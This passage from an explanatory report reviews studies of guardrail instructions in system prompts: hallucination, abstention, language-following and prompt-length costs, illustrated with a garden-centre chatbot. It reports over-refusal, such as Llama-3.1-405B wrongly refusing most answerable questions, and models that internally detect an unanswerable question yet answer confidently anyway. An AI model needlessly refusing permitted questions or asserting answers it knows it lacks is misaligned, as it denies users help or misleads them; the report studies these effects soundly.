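The team later tested GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). According to a commercial summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, GPT-5 hallucinated in 65 percent of cases without the prompt and 7.67 percent with it. If those figures are right, GPT-5 hallucinated more than GPT-4o without the prompt but much less with it, so an operator who compared the two models only without the prompt would have picked the wrong one.

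The next table puts these results beside the legal chatbot and the small Qwen model that kept using tools it didn't have.

| Model and task | Without the instruction | With it | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B trained to reason, missing tool | 90.2% | 87.5% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal chatbot | 0.82 per turn | 0.77 per turn | 6% |
| Six models, planted medical details | 66% | 44% | 33% |
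| GPT-4o, planted medical details | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| GPT-5, planted medical details | 65% | 7.7% | 88% |

The instruction helped most when a strong model was given input containing a false detail. A model with extensive medical knowledge may detect that a test's name is unfamiliar, and the instruction then makes it more likely to flag the name. But the table's rows differ in model, task and wording, so they can't show which factor matters most.

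Another limitation of the medical test is that every case contained a false detail, so a model that questioned everything would have got a perfect score. A doctor would find such a model useless on real cases, where nearly all the details are true. To measure this problem, the researchers would have needed some cases without a false detail.

GPT-5, the newest model in the table, came out in August 2025, so none of these figures come from a model that an operator would choose today. *HalluHard* (2026), a test made of difficult conversations, covers some later models, but it measures the effect of web search rather than of a guardrail instruction. Web search lowered the average hallucination rate of GPT-5.2 Thinking from 53.8 to 38.2 percent and that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0 to 30.2 percent. On coding questions, however, Opus 4.5 hallucinated slightly more with search than without.

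### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some leave out a necessary fact, as when someone asks how much of a drug to give their dog and says the vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, concern the future, or are a matter of taste. The datasets also include answerable questions, so the test can detect a model that abstains too readily.

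It uses two measures:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{abstentions on unanswerable questions}}{\text{all unanswerable questions}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{abstentions on unanswerable questions}}{\text{all abstentions}}$$

Low recall means the model often answers when it shouldn't, and low precision means many of its abstentions are mistakes. Without a special prompt, the best of the 20 models, Qwen2.5 32B, had an average recall of 0.71. A version of the same model with extra training in reasoning averaged 0.43, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.66 to 0.46 after similar training.

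Kirichenko and colleagues then wrote a long system prompt. Its instructions include not guessing when there isn't enough evidence for a definite answer, but to "respond 'I don't know'", and asking for clarification when a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. They found that this prompt raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision. They show the size of the gain only in graphs.

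The gain may not come entirely from the instructions. The prompt also includes facts, such as the model's lack of internet access and its December 2023 knowledge cutoff, which could account for much of any improvement on questions about recent events. The grader, another language model, also counted an answer with sufficient caveats as an abstention, so the prompt could raise the score by making the models hedge more. But an answer that begins with a warning and then gives a dose is still dangerous for a customer with a sick dog.

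Even so, this is better evidence for guardrail instructions than the medical test, because a model could not do well on both measures by doubting everything. The researchers recommend the prompt as a practical aid but think it is unlikely to give models the ability to reason about uncertainty.

### An instruction to be brief

Some instructions meant for other purposes make hallucination worse. Many operators tell their assistant to keep answers short because customers dislike reading long ones on a phone. Giskard, the testing company behind RealHarm, studied the effect of such instructions in *Phare* (2025), a test in English, French and Spanish.

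The company's researchers, quoted by DIGIT, found that instructions such as "answer this question briefly" made most of the tested models less reliable on facts. In the most extreme cases, "hallucination resistance" fell by 20 percent. Dora (2025) presents the results as a first release in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

A likely reason is that correcting a mistake takes more words than going along with it. If a customer asks how long the spring discount lasts, "until 31 May" is shorter than explaining that the shop has no spring discount. An operator could add an exception, such as "Keep answers short, but always correct a mistaken assumption." The Phare figures don't show whether that would be enough, so the operator would have to test the two instructions together.

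### Why some hallucinations survive

The instruction "Say so if you don't know" can work only if the model detects internally that the answer is missing, and there is good evidence that this often happens. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to say so. Kirichenko and colleagues saw this in models' written reasoning, which expressed doubt before the models gave a definite answer anyway.

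Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used this internal signal to train models. They asked a model each question ten times and called the question known if at least seven answers were right, and unknown if at least seven were wrong. The model's internal activity differed between the two groups. They then retrained part of a single layer to make the difference larger, so that the model would abstain on unknown questions.

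This method, called CASAL, reduced hallucinations by about 30 to 40 percent on several sets of short questions. It hardly changed how often the model refused questions it knew. That rate went from 7.9 to 7.3 percent on one set and from 18.2 to 19.9 percent on another. But accuracy on the known questions in the second set fell from 91.1 to 85.1 percent. The study supports the idea that models often have a usable signal that they don't use, but it doesn't compare the training with an instruction.

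Errors that come from a strong association, such as saying that Obama was born in Chicago, may give no signal of uncertainty, so even a firmly worded instruction does little to prevent them.

Suppose the garden centre's assistant gives 150 hallucinated answers per 1,000 questions. In 100 of them the model has some internal sign that it lacks the answer, and in 50 it has none. If an instruction makes the model abstain in 60 of the 100, hallucinations fall by 40 percent. Stronger wording might prevent some of the remaining 40 answers in that group, but it would probably not affect the 50 where the model has no such sign.

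A model can have low confidence in correct answers as well as hallucinated ones. For example, it may correctly answer that lavender tolerates chalky soil, but with low confidence. An instruction that makes the model abstain whenever its confidence is low will therefore remove some correct answers too, and stronger wording will remove more.

### Correct answers that go missing

Some models abstain too much without any instruction to do so. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large open model from 2024, had the lowest hallucination rate on one task when counting only the questions each model answered. But it wrongly refused 56.77 percent of the answerable questions. Newer models may behave quite differently, so the figure is now useful mainly as a warning about hallucination rates that leave out refusals.

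It also isn't quite a rate of needless abstention, since Llama would surely have got some of the refused questions wrong. An operator can measure needless abstention by counting how often adding the instruction turns a correct answer into "I don't know", asking each question several times because the model's answers vary.

The share of unanswerable questions also matters. For example, an assistant might abstain on 70 percent of unanswerable questions and 5 percent of answerable ones.

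| Set of 1,000 questions | Unanswerable | Correct abstentions | Mistaken abstentions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A balanced test | 500 | 350 | 25 | 93% |
| A shop's real questions | 50 | 35 | about 48 | 42% |

The assistant behaves identically in both rows, but in the shop more than half of its abstentions are mistakes, because most customers ask questions it could answer. High precision on a test such as AbstentionBench therefore doesn't guarantee that customers will rarely get an unnecessary "I don't know".

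Wording can also make a model more likely to refuse for reasons unrelated to what it knows. Qwen3-8B refused more harmless questions when Qi, Lyu and colleagues (*Please refuse to answer me!*, 2026) told it to put safety above helpfulness. An operator who combines "be safe" with "don't guess" may not know which instruction caused a refusal.

### How people react to "I am unable to answer"

Customers may prefer a wrong answer to no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to rate an assistant over 18 questions and answers. All saw correct answers and hallucinations. Some also saw refusals, either rarely or often, and with or without a reason such as a lack of relevant information. The researchers prepared all the answers in advance with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and wrote the hallucinations to match the correct answers in topic and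 format.

Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with hallucinations, and least with refusals, although they rated hallucinations as less accurate than correct answers. Giving a reason for a refusal made it more acceptable only when refusals were rare.

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that people trust an assistant's answers more when it sometimes declines to answer. Participants did not rate the answers of a refusing assistant as more accurate than those of one that never refused. People with a strong desire for definite answers judged the refusing assistants more harshly and were also worse at telling correct answers from hallucinations.

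The participants had no stake in the answers. They did not drive to a closed shop or lose the price of a tree, so their ratings reflect the annoyance of a refusal but not the later consequences of a false answer. The garden centre's own satisfaction survey would also miss those consequences if it appeared at the end of each chat. An instruction that prevents harmful errors could therefore lower the shop's ratings.

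The refusals in the study were also blunt. The basic wording was "I'm unable to answer that question", with no suggestion of where else to ask. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people accept a refusal more readily when it is informative or redirects them. Instructing the assistant to give the shop's phone number when it refuses may therefore annoy fewer customers than these results suggest.

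### When the exchange is worth making

Suppose the garden centre tests an instruction on 1,000 questions and gets these results, which are invented for illustration:

| Answer | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 750 |
| Hallucination | 150 | 90 |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 160 |

The instruction removes 60 hallucinations and loses 50 correct answers. Let $c_H$ be the cost of a hallucination, meaning how much worse it is for the customer and the shop than "I don't know". Let $c_L$ be the cost of a lost answer, meaning how much worse "I don't know" is than the correct answer. The instruction pays if

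$$60\,c_H > 50\,c_L, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \frac{c_H}{c_L} > \frac{50}{60} \approx 0.83$$

The 110 withdrawn answers included 60 hallucinations and 50 correct answers, so the instruction is worth keeping if a hallucination is more than 0.83 times as bad as a lost correct answer. Under the scoring rule that penalises wrong answers, this is a confidence threshold of about 45 percent, the share of withdrawn answers that were correct. Most shops would say that a false answer is at least as bad as a missing one, which would justify the instruction. If it removed 200 correct answers along with the same 60 hallucinations, a hallucination would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad as a lost answer for the instruction to be worth keeping.

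The conclusion can change with the subject. The next table uses invented costs for each subject and assumes that the same 60 and 50 answers all concern that subject.

| Subject | Cost of a hallucination | Cost of a lost answer | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a rose got its name | £0.10 | £0.50 | £19 loss |
| Sunday opening hours | £5 | £1 | £250 gain |
| Refunds for dead trees | £40 | £1 | £2,350 gain |
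| Whom to ring after a child swallows slug pellets | £20 | £1,000 | £48,800 loss |

The last row shows that a serious subject doesn't automatically favour caution. A parent who gets a dead phone number soon discovers the mistake and is only a little worse off than one who is told "I don't know". For such questions the shop should put the correct number in the system prompt, which avoids both errors and the time they waste.

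Real questions cover all these subjects, and the hallucinations that an instruction removes may be the less harmful ones. Suppose 58 of the 60 removed hallucinations are stories about roses that cost the shop 10p each, and two are invented refund policies that cost £40 each. Removing them saves £85.80, so if the 50 lost answers cost £1 each, the shop gains £35.80. If the instruction instead removes 60 rose stories and leaves the two refund errors, it saves only £6 and the shop loses £44. The hallucination rate falls from 15 to 9 percent in both cases.

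The worse outcome is quite plausible, because so many shops have a 30-day refund rule that the model may state one without hedging, while it may hedge about an obscure rose. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) makes a similar point about advice for orthodontists. It sorts the errors of five models into clinical, operational and epistemic levels of severity, because an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol would lead a clinician to do very different things.

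A shop can do the same with its own test by reading every hallucination that remains after the instruction is added and recording what a customer might do because of it. With only two refund errors in 1,000 answers, a test could miss them by chance, so the shop should also write extra questions about refunds and any other subject where a false answer would be expensive.

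## Whether language instructions keep answers in the right language

Operators usually try to prevent wrong-language answers with one line in the system prompt: "Always answer in the user's language." The line doesn't make clear which language to use in conversations like these three, where each customer has so far written to the garden centre in Polish.

| Next message | Language of that message | What the customer probably wants |
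|---|---|---|
| An English question about Saturday deliveries | English | English or Polish |
| A Polish request to make a pasted English letter politer | Polish and English | English |
| Only "Rosa canina?" | None, because the name is Latin | Polish |

Query-following, which uses the language of the latest message, gives English in the first case and no clear answer in the other two. Context-anchoring, which stays in the language of the conversation so far, gives Polish in all three, which is wrong for the letter. In the first case, the right language depends on why the customer switched. A customer who wants to show the reply to an English-speaking neighbour needs English, but one who copied the question from the shop's website may still prefer Polish.

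### How multilingual people switch

Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bilingual*, observed 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and the creole Papiamentu. Each student had two five-minute chats with GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick. At most 3.2 percent of the students' messages mixed languages. When students changed language, they usually did so between messages, often going from English to Papiamentu and back.

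The researchers conclude that an assistant should recognise the language of every new message, because one that fixes the language at the start "locks in a choice the user has not made yet". This supports replying in the language of each message by default. But the students never tried an assistant that fixes the language at the start, and nobody asked them which language they wanted replies in.

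The chatbots' system prompt said "Reply ENTIRELY in that detected language. No exceptions," but they still broke this rule. One student wrote in English and got a question in Dutch. Another wrote in Papiamentu, got Spanish, and replied "Speak Papiamentu!" The researchers recorded such mismatches only when the student then switched language, so the study can't show how often the rule failed. It also can't show whether the rule helped, because they had no version without it.

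### When the last message switches language

*Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring* (Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova, 2026) tested the first of the three cases directly. The researchers took 182 English conversations of 3 to 19 turns each from an existing test, translated them into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, and then changed the language of only the user's final message. To answer that message well, the model had to remember something from earlier in the conversation, such as a limit of four words per item.

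The table shows how often each model answered in the language of that final message.

| Model | From English to another language | From another language to English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1% | 7.7% |
| Command R+ | 89.3% | 0.8% |

Kim and colleagues describe GPT-5 as query-following, Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ as context-anchoring, and the other two as mixed. Conversation length affected some models. Gemini 3 Pro switched back to English in 82.4 percent of the shortest conversations but only 60.9 percent of the longest. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of assistants in Southeast Asian languages, also found more wrong-language replies later in conversations, though these replies were usually in English.

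The label "context-anchoring" fits only the right-hand column. If Claude had stayed in the language of the conversation, it would also have kept answering in English when the final message changed from English to another language, but it switched 96.1 percent of the time. Results for pairs without English suggest another explanation. The last column below assumes that any answer not in the language of the final message was in the earlier language.

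| Claude's answers | When that language came last | When it came earlier |
|---|---|---|
| In Arabic rather than Spanish | 81.3% | about 81% |
| In German rather than Chinese | 64.3% | about 65% |
| In another language rather than English | 96.1% | about 92% |

Claude seems to have tended to answer in one language of each pair, almost regardless of which language came last. Kim and colleagues say Claude's results suggest "language-specific biases beyond simple context-anchoring". Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had a similar bias against English when a single message mixed English and Korean.

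### Policy or ability

Kim and colleagues argue that the models differ in policy, not ability, because switching language had little effect on their accuracy. Claude handled 48.5 percent of the final requests correctly when the whole conversation was in another language, and 49.9 percent when the last message was in English, so it evidently understood the English message and could have answered in English. GPT-5 is a partial exception. Its accuracy fell from 58.7 to 52.5 percent, which is more than its scores varied when the researchers repeated one of the tests.

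A policy in this sense does not have to be deliberate. The researchers suspect that training a model to be consistent, and not to give in to users too easily, may make it keep using the earlier language, but they did not test this.

If the difference is only one of policy, we might expect an instruction to change it. Kim and colleagues added "Always respond in the language of the user's most recent message" to the system prompt. This instruction is clearer than the usual rule and leaves no doubt about which language to use in these conversations. The table shows how often three of the models switched back to English with this instruction in place.

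| Model | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 94.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Command R+ | 0.8% | 0.7% |

All three models did worse with the instruction, but by at most 1.1 points, or about eight answers out of 728. Unlike GPT-5, the other two had plenty of room to improve. A score increase of 3, as in the earlier example, multiplies the odds by about twenty and would have raised Claude's rate from 7.7 to about 63 percent, so this instruction barely affected its choice of language.

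Kim and colleagues conclude that simple instructions do not easily override the behaviour. But they tried only one wording, which didn't name the language as "Answer in English" does. They also left out Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, whose mixed behaviour might have been easier to change. They ran the models in non-thinking mode, and the assistant's earlier replies were translated text rather than the model's own. All five models now have successors, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on the newer models.

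### The same rule helps one model and harms another

Oh and colleagues ran a controlled test of a more detailed instruction on their messages that mix English and Korean. Their system prompt stated the test's rules for judging answers, both for mixed sentences and for pasted text. They also tried adding four worked examples. The table gives the share of English sentences with Korean phrases that were answered in English.

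| Model | No rule | Rule | Rule and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57.4% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| EXAONE 4 | 52.3% | 45.7% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2% | 26.0% | 2.7% |

The rule nearly solved the problem for Gemini 3 Pro but made all three open models worse. With the examples, Qwen 2.5 almost stopped answering in English. The instruction to "apply the Matrix Language Frame (MLF) principle" may have been too technical for the smaller models. A plainer version might have worked better, but the researchers did not test one. On Korean questions about English text, the rule changed most models' results by only a few points, though OLMo 3.1 fell from 77.8 to 55.1 percent.

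All five models nearly always answer in the language the prompt names, so an operator can have software choose the language and write its name into the input. NeuralTrust's commercial *language validator* does a simple version of this. It detects the language of each request and, if that differs from the one the operator set, adds a line asking the model to respond in the set language.

The garden centre serves customers in two languages, so it would need software to choose between them. The software could use the language of the latest message if that is clearly Polish or English, and otherwise keep the previous language. It would still choose the wrong language for the pasted letter unless it could distinguish a request to edit from a question. Naming the language is also untested on conversations like those of Kim and colleagues, so it is unclear whether doing so would have made Claude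 Opus 4.5 answer in English.

### A developer's report on repeated rules

A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 ignores explicit language instructions*, suggests that wording and layout can matter too. The developer's chatbot searched a mostly German-language website. When a user asked in English when the next semester started, GPT-5 answered in German, although the prompt stated in two places that it must use the language of the latest message. An older model did not have this problem with the same setup. The German pages may have influenced GPT-5's choice of language more than the instruction did.

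The developer later rewrote the prompt and reported that GPT-5 "now seems to respond in the correct language more reliably." The new prompt drops a section that repeated the rule, puts a short version of the rule at the top, and says that the rule has the highest priority. The report is anecdotal and gives no count of answers before or after the rewrite. It can't show that the repetition was the problem, because the developer made several changes at once and the new prompt still states the rule twice.

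Another forum user pointed out that tools add their own messages, so a model might treat a German search result as the latest message, and suggested telling the model to ignore the language of outside material. The explanation is plausible, and an operator could test it by running the same questions with and without that instruction.

The language of the prompt may also matter. *LinguaMap* (2026) found that the open model Qwen-3-32B answered in the right language much less reliably when prompts mixed languages. An English system prompt followed by Polish messages is arguably such a mixture, so the garden centre could try translating its prompt into Polish for Polish customers.

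### Training on the token where the language slips

A developer with access to the weights can train the model to avoid switching languages. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts whole answers, even though the error may be one word in an otherwise good answer. *TLPO*, a method published by Samsung SDS researchers in April 2026, adjusts only the point where the language first goes wrong. This makes sense because a token in the right language is nearly always among the model's top candidates at that point.

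The software lets the model answer a prompt and finds the first token in the wrong language. It takes the 16 most probable candidates at that point and extends each by three tokens, since a single character can be spread over several. Each candidate then gets a reward $R_i$ that depends on whether wrong-language text appeared. Training pushes the candidate's probability up or down according to

$$A_i = \frac{p_i\,(R_i - \mu)}{Z}$$

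where $p_i$ is the model's original probability for the candidate, $\mu$ is the average reward weighted by those probabilities, and $Z$ scales the pushes so that their sizes add up to 1.

Suppose the next word in a Korean answer has only four candidates, and the reward is 1 for the right language and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then 0.4.

| Candidate | Probability | Reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
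| Russian word | 50% | 0 | −0.417 |
| First Korean word | 30% | 1 | +0.375 |
| Second Korean word | 10% | 1 | +0.125 |
| Chinese word | 10% | 0 | −0.083 |

The first Korean word was three times as probable as the second, so it gets three times the boost. The aim is to suppress words in the wrong languages while keeping the model's preferences among words in the right one.

The researchers compared this with three older methods on four small open models, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese.

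| Training | Answers with no wrong-language word | Accuracy on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 58.4% |
| Example answers | 99.1% | 50.7% |
| Preferred answers (DPO) | 98.3% | 55.9% |
| Preferred answers (ORPO) | 97.3% | 55.1% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% |

TLPO removed about three quarters of the faulty answers with almost no loss of accuracy. But these figures don't count English as an error, so an answer to a Korean customer entirely in English would apparently pass. When the researchers trained and tested the models with English counted as an error, the share of clean answers rose from 63.3 to 77.6 percent, and accuracy fell from 58.2 to 56.2 percent. Some of the English words counted as errors were probably names or technical terms that belonged in the answer.

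TLPO addresses slips that happen while the model is writing. Its training assumes a known target language, so it doesn't teach a model which language a customer wants after a switch. Oh and colleagues' preference training of OLMo 3.1 did address that choice.

Developers can also steer a model towards a language by changing its internal activity while it answers. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) recommends using this alongside explicit language instructions, not instead of them, and warns that strong steering can change an answer's meaning or make it nonsensical. The garden centre cannot steer a model it rents in this way.

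### Checking the finished answer

Operators can check an answer's language before the customer sees it. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) describes a check that its researchers used for grading. The software removes formulas and code, splits the rest into pieces and identifies the language of each. For a language with its own script, at least 75 percent of a piece's letters must belong to that script. For other languages, the software uses a statistical detector and discards any piece that the detector can't identify with 90 percent confidence. The answer passes if at least 90 percent of the remaining pieces are in the right language.

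A ten-sentence Polish answer with one English sentence could therefore pass. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), human reviewers found mixed languages in 9.5 percent of 972 answers, but an automatic rule that required three quarters of the letters to be in the requested language rarely detected the mixing. Another 12.7 percent of the answers had no identifiable language, often because they were only an option letter. The garden centre's assistant would produce similar answers, such as "10–4". A stricter threshold would catch more mixing but also reject more answers with Latin plant names.

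When an answer fails the check, the software can ask the model for another. This works well for random slips, because if 2 percent of answers contain one and attempts are independent, only 0.04 percent will fail twice. Retrying works badly when a model consistently answers in the wrong language, as Claude Opus 4.5 did 92.3 percent of the time after a switch to English. At that rate, about 45 percent of answers would still be wrong after ten independent attempts.

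Repeated attempts at the same conversation are not independent. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5 three times on the conversations that switched from Spanish to English. It answered in the right language 94.9 percent of the time, and 96.2 percent of conversations had the same outcome in all three runs. If the errors were independent, only about 85 percent would have. At least half of the errors must have come from conversations that failed every time, where a plain retry would probably fail again. Naming the language in the retry is better because it changes the input.

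Guardrails AI's *correct language*, a ready-made check, translates a wrong-language answer instead of asking for a new one. It therefore doesn't rely on the model to follow instructions, but the translation may add its own errors, such as a wrong plant name or wrong refund conditions. Both remedies also require knowing which language to expect. A check that only compares the answer's language with that of the latest message would flag the politer English letter as a failure.

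### Faults that no instruction can repair

A serving fault can corrupt the token probabilities after the model has taken the language instruction into account. An instruction would therefore not have prevented the stray Thai characters in Claude's answers in 2025, even if the model had followed it perfectly. TLPO would not have helped either, because it changes the model's weights, and the fault was not in the weights.

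An operator may not be able to tell that a server is at fault. *Started seeing GPT 4.1 in eastus2 responding in spanish* (V, March 2026) describes a model on Microsoft's Azure service that replied in Spanish to English messages three times in two days, even though its prompt told it to keep the original language and "Never translate". The model's job was to rewrite users' questions, so they might have noticed only that the assistant answered badly.

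The only reply to V, which was AI-generated, recommended a stronger instruction, repeated near the end of the prompt, and a check of the output language. Nobody has established the cause, which could be a server fault or an occasional lapse by the model. V could test for a regional server fault by sending the saved inputs many times to Azure servers in another region. If Spanish appeared only in the original region, V would have good evidence of a fault to send to Microsoft. Until Microsoft fixed it, V could use a language check to catch the Spanish rewrites and resend those requests to the other region.

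## What guardrail instructions cost

V was advised to strengthen the instruction and repeat it near the end of the prompt. This is so easy that an operator may do it after every complaint, so prompts tend to grow. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) studied the rule files that programmers write for coding assistants and found that 50 to 80 percent of changes were additions. Each new line can cause needless abstentions and affect answers unrelated to the original complaint.

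### A word limit that made Claude worse at coding

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how one such line affected Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Opus 4.7, a model Anthropic was about to release, tended to write at length. The company trained the model to be briefer and also added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more detail.

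Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality, so Anthropic released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. Users were already complaining that Claude Code had got worse. To find out why, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation). They used a broader set of tests than before, and one showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic deleted the line on 20 April.

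Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. A model builds on what it has already written, so the 25-word limit, which had no exception for difficult tasks, may have cut out reasoning the model needed. In the Phare tests, instructions to be brief had also made models less reliable on facts.

The line explains only a few days of the complaints described in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and introduced a bug on 26 March that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. It fixed both by 10 April. One user reported that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after 20 April, but quoted the wording "short and concise", which differs from the two word limits. Anthropic may well have removed the limits and left other lines in place.

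A small drop in quality is hard to detect. Suppose the garden centre's assistant gets 70 percent of test questions right, and a new line in its system prompt lowers this to 67 percent. If the shop tests each version on a different random set of questions, it needs about 3,750 questions per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 percent significance level. It needs fewer if it asks both versions the same questions. For example, if the new line turns 6 percent of the answers from right to wrong and corrects another 3 percent, about 780 questions are enough. With only 50 questions, the shop could find a serious fault but would probably miss a drop this small.

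Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and continues to test removing individual lines. Changes that might make the model less capable get a trial period and a gradual release. Removing a line from the full prompt is a better test than trying the line by itself, because instructions can interact. For example, Anthropic says the word limits did damage "in combination with other prompt changes".

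The same instructions can affect models very differently, so it is worth testing each model separately. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, adding safety instructions to the system prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points, while the scores of three stronger models changed by between −0.3 and +0.4 points. Checks that ran outside the prompt while the agents worked raised the scores of all six tested models by 2.8 to 7.7 points.

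### How many instructions a model can follow

Adding an instruction can also make a model less likely to follow the existing ones. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. When the list had 500 words, the best model included only 68 percent of them. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) repeated the test with newer models, which reached 100 percent at 500 words. When the list had 5,000 words, GPT-5.5 still included about 99 percent.

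Other kinds of instruction are much harder to combine. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to twelve constraints at a time, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. GPT-5.5 was again the best model, but when given seven constraints, it satisfied all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the models fell below half with three or fewer.

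One reason for the difference is that a required word has to appear only once, while a forbidden letter affects the whole answer. The tests also measure success differently. Arize counts the share of instructions followed, and Vasileva counts the answers that follow every instruction. If a model follows each of $k$ instructions with probability $p$, and its failures are independent, its chance of following them all is $p^k$:

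| Chance of following each instruction | All of 5 | All of 10 | All of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 13% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 1.5% |

Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent. Each added constraint also reduced the probability $p$ to 92.2 percent of its previous value, on average across the models, so the actual decline is steeper than in any row of the table.

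Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found a similar decline when a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote short essays under many rules at once. It followed every rule in 93.8 percent of essays with ten rules, 23.8 percent with 40 and none with 80. Formatting the rules as headings and bullets, plain lines, prose or a table made no consistent difference. Moving them from the system prompt to the user's message helped two of the five models tested and hurt two others.

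These tests are harsher than a shop's prompt because nearly all their rules apply to every answer. The garden centre might have 40 rules, but the ones on refunds don't apply to a question about pruning. The rules most at risk are those that always apply, such as rules about language, length, tone and unsupported claims. Adding one of these is therefore riskier than adding a rule for one rare question.

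Models follow instructions less reliably in long conversations. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined an agent that helps people reflect and has to keep its replies to two sentences. Early in a session, 82 percent of its replies met the limit, compared with 62 percent after the fifteenth turn. A new rule also has less effect when the input is already long. In *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), which tested rules for coding agents, a new rule raised compliance by 37 to 42 percentage points in a short exchange, but by only 7 to 28 points with about 15,000 or 40,000 tokens of input.

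*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a 2024 test in which the share of requirements that models met rose by an average of 22.3 points when all the requirements were repeated at the end of the input. Giving the model more attempts helps less than repetition. Vasileva found that letting a model correct itself, or choosing the best of five answers, allowed it to handle only one or two more constraints.

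An operator can also load a rule only when it applies. Anthropic moved Claude Code's instructions for reviewing code out of the system prompt and into a separate file that the model opens when needed. The garden centre could have its software add the refund rules only when a customer asks about a refund. But if the software fails to recognise such a question, the model will answer it without the rules.

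### Rules that models take too literally

The Claude Code team reviewed its system prompt and found that some instructions were right about 90 percent of the time, according to Willison's (2026) interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. One instruction told the model always to check its work after changing what users see on screen, which is unnecessary if it has only corrected a word.

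A rule that doesn't fit every case does more damage in a model that follows instructions well. Suppose a garden centre's prompt says "Always ask for the order number before discussing a delivery." This suits nine customers in ten, but the tenth only wants to know whether the shop delivers to a certain village. In 10,000 such conversations, a model that always follows the rule asks 1,000 customers for a number they don't have, while a model that follows it half the time asks 500.

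Breunig suspects that something similar happened with Claude's web searches. The Fable 5 prompt specified one search for a single fact, three to five for a medium task, and five to ten for deeper research. The Fable 5.1 prompt tells Claude to use as many as it needs to answer well, "and no more". Based only on comparing the two prompts, Breunig guesses that the older model may have followed the numbers too literally.

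Such rules are one reason Anthropic cut Claude Code's prompt by more than 80 percent for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) gives the example of an old instruction to write, by default, no comments (notes in the code for human readers). Anthropic knew the instruction was wrong for some complex code but accepted that because older models wrote so many incorrect comments. The new instruction is to match the surrounding code, including its "comment density".

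Anthropic also found contradictory instructions within single requests, such as "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The conflicting instructions came from different sources, including the system prompt and the user. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to reason more.

Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* recorded the prompt that Claude Code sends to each model. For Opus 4.8, the prompt shrank from 2,686 words to 830 with the memory feature on (a 69 percent cut) or 514 with it off (81 percent). The smaller models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, still received 2,094 words. A company using a cheaper model therefore has little reason to make the same cut.

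OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly recommends describing the desired result and leaving the model to choose the steps. OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.6, quoted by Willison, reports that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent in a sample of internal coding tests. These results support removing repetition and unnecessary detail from coding prompts, but they don't show that a shop can safely delete an instruction against inventing refund policies. Anthropic found "no measurable loss" from its cut, but it had also found none in its first tests of the word limits.

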